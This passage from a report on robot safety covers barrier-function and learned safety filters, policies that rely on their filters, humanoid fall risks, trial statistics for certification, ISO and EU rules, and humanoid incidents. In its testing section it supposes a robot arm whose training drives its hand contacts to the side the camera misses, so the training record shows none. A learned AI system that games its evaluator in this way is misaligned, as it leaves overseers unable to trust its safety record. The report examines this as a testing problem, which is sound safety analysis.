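$$D=v_{\text{person}}(t_{\text{react}}+t_{\text{stop}})+v_{\text{robot}}\,t_{\text{react}}+s_{\text{stop}}+e .$$

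The terms are the distance the person can walk before the robot stops, the distance the robot moves before it starts braking, its braking distance $s_{\text{stop}}$, and the measurement error $e$. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the error is 10 cm. The cup-carrying arm, moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², then needs a protective distance of 77 cm. The barrier function above, with $\alpha=2$, would allow the arm to approach at that speed when it is 45 cm away.

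The difference comes mainly from the assumptions. The older rule, speed-and-separation monitoring, assumes that the person might walk straight at the robot, and it already includes the reaction time and the error. A barrier function accounts for all of these only if its designers include them. The older rule also needs less information, because it does not use the arm's direction of motion relative to the hand.

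Its drawback is that the robot can do very little next to a seated person. Slowing to 0.1 m/s reduces the protective distance to 35 cm, but even an arm that barely moves would have to stay 26 cm away. The arm could not pass 20 cm from a hand to deliver a cup, which a barrier function would permit. Factories can often arrange the work so that people stay farther away, but a robot that serves drinks has to come close to them.

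### Does a barrier filter help a large robot model?

A filter that applies a barrier function to a vision-language-action model has to find the obstacles. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter named AEGIS, in which a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to name the single most critical obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and the software uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to represent it as a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid. It encloses the gripper in another ellipsoid, and $h$ is the shortest distance between the two. Correcting an action takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

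The researchers also created SafeLIBERO, the benchmark later used in *SafeDojo*. They tested AEGIS on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from Physical Intelligence, and report large gains in both safety and task success. *SafeDojo* tested the same filter on a different model, OpenVLA-OFT, and found that it lowered task success and safe success. In the table comparing these results, the figures from Hu and colleagues cover both obstacle levels with the robot's rotation switched off, and those from *SafeDojo* are for Level I.

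| Policy | No collision | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | At most 18.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | At least 46.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 63.9% | 52.12% | 39.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.38% | 28.50% |

Hu and colleagues do not report safe success, but their other two figures set bounds on it. If 77.9% of attempts had no collision and 68.1% succeeded, then at least 46.0% must have succeeded without a collision. The gain on $\pi_{0.5}$ therefore also holds for safe success. The collision figures for OpenVLA-OFT are averages over the 16 tasks in *SafeDojo*.

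AEGIS prevented collisions in both studies. On OpenVLA-OFT, it also cut the share of completed tasks that involved a collision from 25% to 12%, the lowest of any method in that comparison. The filter also changed how often the robot completed tasks. On one long task with two objects to place, the filtered robot never hit the obstacle but never completed the task, while the unfiltered robot completed it in 38% of attempts. When the robot had to put orange juice in a basket, however, the filter reduced collision-free attempts from 64% to 40%.

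The starting policies probably explain much of the difference. $\pi_{0.5}$ hit the obstacle in four out of five attempts, and Hu and colleagues observed that it often knocked obstacles over, which then hid the target object, so preventing the collision also prevented the failure. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for individual tasks. In two of the eight scenarios where the robot had to pick out a particular object, success rose from 6% to 92% and from 0% to 74%. These two account for 20 of the 26.5 percentage points that AEGIS gained on average across the eight. The averages of these results match those of Hu and colleagues, so they are probably the same data and not an independent replication.

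OpenVLA-OFT in *SafeDojo* had already learned from collision-free demonstrations, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent. But each correction still carried a risk. Hu and colleagues explain that AEGIS can push the robot into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to return to its task. They saw this problem when the robot could also rotate its gripper. AEGIS raised average success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but lowered success on the long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. Neither paper applied AEGIS to both policies, so differences in how the researchers set up the filter could also have contributed to the difference in results.

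Tests on real arms are inconclusive. Over 50 trials per method in *SafeDojo*, AEGIS raised safe completions from five to eight and lowered total completions from ten to nine. Hu and colleagues tested two tasks on a real Franka arm and report that AEGIS avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but they present the comparison as a video and give no success rates.

AEGIS mathematically guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. Collisions still occurred in 22% of attempts. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors, in which the software picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or trimmed away too many of its points. The same trimming could leave out a person's fingertips, because they are far from the centre of the hand. The guarantee also doesn't cover the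 rest of the robot's arm, so its elbow could still hit somebody.

These errors also show that AEGIS is less independent than its simple geometry makes it seem. It relies on camera images and a large neural network to find the hazard, so glare could mislead both the policy and the filter, a common-cause failure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a design with two loops. The slow loop runs about once a second and uses language and vision models to monitor the task and translate instructions into formal rules. The fast loop uses barrier functions to correct each movement. A contact or distance sensor connected directly to the fast loop would let it respond to a hand that the slow loop had missed.

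### Filters that learn what danger is

A minimum distance cannot express every hazard. A cup can spill without coming near anyone, and some people feel uncomfortable with a robot that others find safe. Yang and colleagues let users define the limit with a method called SECURE. In its coffee-serving version, users do this without demonstrating an actual accident. The robot holds a cup still while the user moves an arm around it to show which positions feel safe and which feel nearly dangerous. The user also tilts the cup to show how much tilt is too much.

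A neural network then learns a barrier function $h$ that is positive for the safe examples and negative for the near-dangerous ones. While the robot is operating, the software samples several actions from its policy, discards those that break the barrier condition and averages the rest. If the average breaks the condition, the software picks the acceptable action closest to it. If too few actions pass, the software samples more widely.

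In a simulated task where a robot arm had to push a tall block without toppling it, SECURE reduced dangerous attempts from 31.3% to zero and raised success from 52.9% to 96.6%, compared with the same kind of policy without a filter. When a real robot cut food beside a person's arm, the knife touched the arm in all ten attempts without the filter and in none with it. This is encouraging, but even if the true contact rate with the filter were 26%, ten attempts without contact would still happen about one time in twenty.

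The learned function is an approximation. In a simulated navigation task with a known correct answer, it classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. It also became too permissive when the training data contained far more safe examples than dangerous ones, as is usual with rare hazards. Yang and colleagues state that SECURE offers empirical assurances, not absolute guarantees. They also report strong results with up to 50% of the labels wrong. This is doubtful, because labels that are randomly wrong half the time carry no information.

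Twelve people later tried the coffee-serving robot while reaching for books. With a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations, the average safety rating was almost the same whether the filter had learned from each person's own examples or from everyone's (35.4 and 35.3 out of 42). With policies trained on one person's demonstrations, the filter trained on everyone's examples scored slightly higher (33.3 against 31.3). The study was too small to show a statistically significant difference. One participant said that with a filter trained on everyone's examples, the robot seemed to aim the cup at their face.

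*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses hazards that are hard to describe even with a demonstration. The paper's robot must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. If it pulls the closed end up too sharply, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag, so the filter must act before the spill is visible.

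Their latent safety filter uses a world model that makes its predictions in a compressed form $z$ instead of full images. People label images in which something has spilled, and a classifier learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for those states. The software then calculates a safety value:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This value is the worst score the robot will encounter if it does everything it can to stay safe. Suppose the bag looks fine now, with a score of 0.8, but every available action eventually leads to a score of −0.5 or lower. The value is then −0.5 at best, and the robot can no longer avoid the spill. To leave a margin, the filter replaces the policy's action with its own safest one when the predicted value drops to 0.3.

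In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%. Another learned filter, which estimated the probability of a violation, was very sensitive to its settings. Safe success was 68% with a risk limit of 0.1 but only 8% with a limit of 0.05, because the robot left 70% of attempts unfinished at the lower limit.

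On the real arm, the latent filter reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6% for a policy deliberately trained to grasp the bag badly. With the filter, the policy still spilled in about a quarter of its 15 attempts, but usually less than 5% of the bag's contents, compared with about 85% in many attempts without it. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter. The filter also slowed or overrode a person steering the arm by remote control.

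This protection relies on human labels, so it shares some of the instructor's weaknesses. A person who labels images cannot mark a spill hidden behind the bag, and the filter may learn that such a spill is safe. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could do the labelling, but it would work from the same images. In their block-lifting test, the policy and the filter also used the same world model, so one wrong prediction could cause errors in both. The bag experiment used 150 demonstrations of real spills, and researchers could not easily collect similar examples of accidents that endanger people.

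Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter can only protect against failures that its world model represents. When they trained a simulated car's model without right turns, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. That error was cautious, but a filter whose model was trained without slippery cups could treat an unsafe state as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy followed this work in 2025 with filters that account for the model's uncertainty and are designed to guard against failures in unfamiliar situations.

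### Policies that come to rely on the filter

A filter that runs during training can prevent accidents, but it also hides the consequences of bad actions. If the filter always brakes before the arm reaches a person's hand, training gives the policy little feedback that would teach it to brake.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 simulated agents to measure this effect. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another, and a filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. They tested each trained policy with the filter on and off. The table shows the success rates for one learning algorithm combined with a Simplex filter that simulated its backup controller. In some runs, the agent received a small penalty whenever the filter intervened.

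| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |

Reliance was therefore not inevitable, and it varied even between runs that differed only in their random starting values. Penalties and a Simplex filter with a predefined safe set each made it less likely.

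Training without the filter also has drawbacks. *FAITH* (2026) reports that task performance fell when the policy had not trained with its filter, because it had not adapted to the corrections. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the filter and its penalty roughly tripled a measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target state. A similar lack of adaptation may have contributed to the poor results with AEGIS in *SafeDojo*, where the policy had never trained with the filter.

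If the filter will always be present, some reliance on it may be acceptable, but reliance makes a filter failure more dangerous. Suppose an independent policy proposes a dangerous movement on 1% of trips, a reliant one does so on 50%, and the filter fails at random on 1% of trips. The independent policy then causes danger on one trip in 10,000 and the reliant one on one in 200. Both would appear almost equally safe in an evaluation with the filter on, but developers can measure reliance by switching the filter off in simulation.

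### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often a good enough fallback for an arm bolted to a table, but a walking humanoid has to keep moving its legs and shifting its weight to stay upright. Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds (90 kg), according to a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. In the report, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore injure someone nearby.

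Under the Simplex rule, a humanoid in mid-stride is in a safe state only if it can still complete a step, regain its balance or lower itself without hitting anyone. All of these take time, power and working joints. The backup controller therefore has to be much more capable than a brake, which makes it harder to verify. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying the stability problem and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

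Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics there, and its co-founder says the base will not fall. Agility's robots already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. The manufacturers told a newspaper that they knew of no serious injuries caused by a humanoid, though few of these robots work near people yet.

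Nvidia is developing Halos, a safety framework for robots. According to Business Report, which summarises a Bloomberg article, Halos combines computing on the robot with external sensors and software that continuously evaluates the surroundings, so that one system can override another that has misread the situation. Fort Robotics, a maker of safety controllers, also combines information from several sensors, including a person's location and pose, so that the robot can do more than stop. External sensors could help with the hidden-hand problem, because a camera on the wall may see what the robot's arm blocks. The product descriptions come from the companies, and neither article gives test results.

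Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, told the *Journal* that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This could reduce unnecessary stops. For example, if the functional system signals that the robot is handing over a cup, the safety system can treat contact as expected. But the exchange can also pass on errors. If the functional system mistakes a person for a cushion and the safety system relies on that report, neither will detect the person. Developers could test for this by sending the safety system false reports and recording whether it still stops the robot.

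## Testing and certification by people other than the trainers

A robot's training scores cannot show that it is safe, because training changes the robot until the scores are high. Suppose the cup-carrying arm touches a person's hand on 40 of 100 trips early in training, and the instructor notices 12 of those touches. By the end it touches the hand on 20 of 100 trips, always on the side the camera misses. The instructor notices none of these, so the training record shows a fall from 12 touches to zero. An independent tester could detect all 20 by putting a dummy hand with a force sensor on the table.

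An outside tester uses measurements that weren't used in training, chooses the test situations, and sets the pass mark before seeing any results. The tester doesn't need to know more about robots than the trainers do.

### What to measure

The basic measure is the safe-success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task without any safety violation. It penalises both a robot that hits people and one that never moves, but it can hide important differences between robots. The table shows invented results for two robots.

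| Result of 100 deliveries | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 95 | 88 |
| Completed without contact | 85 | 86 |
| Light touches | 10 | 0 |
| Hard blows | 0 | 3 |
| Passes within 2 cm, no contact | 4 | 31 |

Robot B has a higher safe-success rate than robot A, 86% against 85%, but most people would rather sit next to A. One of B's three blows happened in a delivery that failed anyway, so that delivery counts the same in the safe-success rate as one in which the arm stopped and waited.

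Testers need to record how severe each contact was. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) list the force of a contact, its duration and the body part it hits as key quantities, and note that all three vary greatly between tasks and between people. They suggest that a robot may need a calibration phase to fit the person working with it. A test with one dummy hand at one height would miss this variation.

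Testers can learn from near misses as well as from contacts. If a motion tracker records the smallest distance between arm and hand on every trip, 100 trips give 100 measurements, whereas the count of contacts may be zero. B made 31 close passes, which suggests that a small sensor error could turn many of them into contacts.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a robot causes harm with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

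$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

At this level of confidence, 100 clean trials rule out only rates above about 3%. If the arm makes 200 deliveries a day, a 3% rate means six touches a day, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one every 50 days. A tester would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

Experiments on physical arms are far smaller. The table shows what tests of different sizes could establish if every trial were clean.

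| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Physical test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Cutting food beside an arm (Yang and colleagues) |
| 15 | 18% | Lifting an open bag of sweets (Nakamura and colleagues) |
| 50 | 5.8% | Five tasks with a box in the way (*SafeDojo*) |
| 100 | 3.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | |

These sample sizes are reasonable for comparing two methods, which was the purpose of the experiments, but too small to certify a robot. When harmful events occur, the upper bound on their rate is even higher. For example, SafeDojo had three collisions in 38 completed trials, a rate of 8% with an upper bound of about 19%.

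A test of 30,000 trials is long but feasible for a short task. At one minute per delivery, including the reset, it takes 500 hours, or about two days with ten identical arms. If a single touch occurs, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough no longer has 95% confidence in it.

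Direct testing becomes impractical when injuries must be even rarer, as Butler and Finelli argued for life-critical software. Designers can instead limit the harm that any contact could do. In the *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, said that his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack the grip strength to crush things. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, so halving its speed cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter. If the hardware enforces the speed limit, this protection doesn't depend on how often the policy makes a mistake.

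### Situations chosen by the tester

The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials. If a tester sets up ten table layouts and runs each ten times, and the danger depends mainly on the layout, the test effectively has ten trials, and the bound is 26%. Simulation can generate thousands of layouts overnight, but the bound then applies to the simulated robot.

The result also covers only the kind of situations that the tester sampled. Suppose glare hides the hand in 1% of deliveries. About 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen trials would include glare, which is too few to say much about it. If the tester stages glare in 300 trials and sees no touch, the rate under glare is below about 1%, and glare adds at most

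$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. Staging thus saves a great deal of work for a known hazard whose frequency the tester can estimate. The other 99% of deliveries still need a bound of their own, and they may contain hazards that nobody has thought of.

A good test would combine staged hazards with situations drawn at random from real workplaces. The trainers should not see either set beforehand. If they do, they can train the robot arm on those layouts, and a clean result will show only that it can handle them safely.

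### Training after the test

A test result belongs to the version of the policy that the tester examined. If the company then trains the robot on another month of human feedback, the new policy may behave differently in situations where the old one was safe. One way to limit the damage is to measure how much has changed. If the new policy acts differently on a share $\delta$ of deliveries, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+\delta .$$

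After 30,000 clean trials, $p_{\text{old}}$ is at most about 0.01%. If further training changes the movement on 2% of deliveries, the bound rises to 2.01%, about what 150 clean trials of the new policy would give. The new policy may well be safer, but the old test cannot show that. Retraining a neural network can slightly alter its output for almost every input, so in practice developers would have to show that small changes are harmless or repeat the test.

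A robot can also pass by chance if the test is repeated enough times. A robot with a true contact rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a touch. If a company submits 20 versions with that rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A tester should therefore report every failed attempt along with the pass, and use new situations for each attempt.

Eder and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that conventional safety assessment assumes experts can examine the finished hardware, task and workplace before anyone uses the robot. A robot that learns new tasks on the job violates that assumption. Even a safe human demonstration may produce an unsafe robot movement, because the robot's hand differs from the person's and the same goal may require a different motion. Experts may therefore need to repeat the assessment to cover what the robot has learned.

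One partial solution is just-in-time certification. Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language, and software uses them to generate a monitor that checks the robot while it works. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, not everything it might do. This would let a tester certify a fixed safety filter once while the policy behind it continues to learn. The certificate would still depend on the filter's sensors and on requirements that cover the new task.

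### What the ISO standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate safety standards for different kinds of robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their integration into a workplace, while ISO 13482 covers service robots. The same cup-carrying arm could therefore come under one standard in a factory and another in a café.

In 2014, Eder and colleagues described the draft of TS 15066, ISO's guidance for industrial robots that share space with people. Under the draft, experts identify the hazards of a particular task and set the limits for speed-and-separation monitoring. Where contact could cause harm, the robot also needs a system that detects contact quickly enough to trigger protection. The draft gives manufacturers a good deal of guidance on the safety function but does not cover how an instructor scored the robot's training.

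The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. According to its abstract, the new edition bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns whether protective systems work when needed.

Legged robots fall into a gap between existing safety standards. According to the ISO proposal for a humanoid standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026 and is expected to be published by mid-2028. That date is consistent with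 *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, which dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. The standard will cover humanoids in industrial environments, so humanoids in homes would remain outside its scope.

Another draft, ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, deals more directly with training. It sets general requirements for the quality, security and privacy of data used to train and test humanoids, from planning a dataset to retiring it. If the final standard treats instructors' labels as part of the dataset, an auditor could ask how the company checked them. But even well-documented labels can be wrong, because an instructor can carefully record a judgement about a touch they never saw.

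Researchers have paid comparatively little attention to such rules. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) is law. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

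Many of its requirements concern what happens when something fails. A loss of power must not create a hazard or cause the machine to drop what it is holding, so an arm that spills hot coffee on someone when the power fails would not comply. If part of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. An emergency stop must work quickly without creating new risks, and manufacturers may not use it as a substitute for other safeguards. A machine must also be stable enough not to overturn during use, which is difficult for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

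In most cases, the manufacturer assesses its own machine because it knows the design in detail, according to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose. For certain riskier products, an outside organisation called a notified body must take part. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which outside assessment is compulsory. One is safety components that rely on machine learning and have wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. The recitals cite dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons. They also apply the requirement to such systems built into a machine, but a machine does not need a second certificate merely because it contains a component that already has one.

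The next table applies this rule to the cup-carrying arm.

| What protects the hand | Outside assessment on this ground? |
|---|---|
| A scanner with a fixed distance rule | No |
| A learned filter that keeps learning in use | Yes |
| A learned filter, fixed before sale | Unclear |
| Only the learned policy that delivers the cup | Depends on whether the policy counts as ensuring a safety function |

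The third case is unclear because the recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions. A neural network with fixed parameters can no longer learn, but it acquired its behaviour through learning. The commercial site Cristal Standards (2025) argues that such a network still counts as self-evolving, but this is one company's reading. The question matters because most of the learned filters described so far could be sold with fixed parameters.

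The rule gives manufacturers a reason to protect people with a simple device instead of a learned one. This is probably good for safety, since simple devices are easier to verify. But when a manufacturer uses a simple device, the rule doesn't require a notified body to examine the robot's policy, even if an instructor trained it to brush past people's hands.

Under the regulation, a company has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. A planned training update would not meet this definition. The original risk assessment has to cover such updates, but the manufacturer can hardly predict what a policy will learn from future feedback.

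### Do the rules reach the training feedback?

The EU's AI Act would have filled part of this gap directly, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's full duties for high-risk AI apply. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not change the list of products that need outside assessment. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper written afterwards still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

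Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that this temporarily leaves manufacturers without AI-specific rules for safety functions, including rules on data governance. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The dates partly support both views. The Machinery Regulation could apply for up to about 18 months without the new AI requirements. But the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties for product-related AI to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then under the Act too. The risk for machinery is that the Commission's version arrives late or turns out weaker.

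The requirements the Commission must carry over include the AI Act's article on data, which covers steps such as annotation and labelling. They could apply to human feedback for the first time, though only for AI that is a safety component or is itself the regulated product. If people label images of spills to train a safety filter, as in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, those labels would probably be covered. Scores used to train the delivery policy might not be covered if a separate scanner provides the safety function. Much would depend on how regulators apply the omnibus's definition of a safety component, which also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

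### Who can stop a release?

A test protects people only if somebody acts on a bad result. If the head of safety reports to the executive responsible for the launch, that executive can overrule the finding, change the pass mark or postpone the test. An outside laboratory has a weaker version of the same problem when the manufacturer chooses and pays it, since a laboratory that often fails robots may lose customers.

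A lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI shows what such a conflict might look like, although its claims are disputed. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also claims that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

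The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* adds the allegation that the company weakened a safety roadmap after showing it to prospective investors and closing a major funding round. Figure AI denies the claims and, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case in court. These reports were written before any court had weighed the evidence, and no later ruling appears to have received coverage.

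Whatever the court decides, companies can reduce such conflicts by writing down the pass mark before the test, giving the tester the raw sensor logs, and sending the results to the board as well as the product team. They can also require the safety lead's signature for a release and allow only the board to overrule a refusal, and only in writing. An outside tester with the right to publish failures would have more influence than one whose report the company may keep private.

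### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Several videos of humanoids behaving dangerously circulated in 2026. The established facts are limited.

- In China, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters and dates the report to 17 September.
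- In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved toward him and made kicking motions until staff stopped it. Adevărul notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could explain the movements.
- A robot danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China, as Mint reports.
- A Chinese robot in training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*.

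None of these reports attributes the behaviour to human feedback. The robots may have followed scripted movements or an operator's commands, or misread a sensor. The videos also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody has published how many hours comparable robots ran without incident, and people are much more likely to share a video of a kick than one in which nothing happens.

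Most of these incidents happened at shows, demonstrations or public attractions. The recitals of the European Union's Machinery Regulation allow companies to display machines that do not meet its requirements at trade fairs and demonstrations if they inform visitors. The stated reason is that such displays would not present any safety risk. This is more plausible for a machine on a platform than for a robot that walks among the audience.

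To find the cause of a kick, investigators would need the robot's commands, sensor readings and software version, and a record of whether a person was controlling it. They could then run earlier versions of the policy on the same sensor readings. If the kick first appeared after a particular round of feedback, they could examine the scores from that round.
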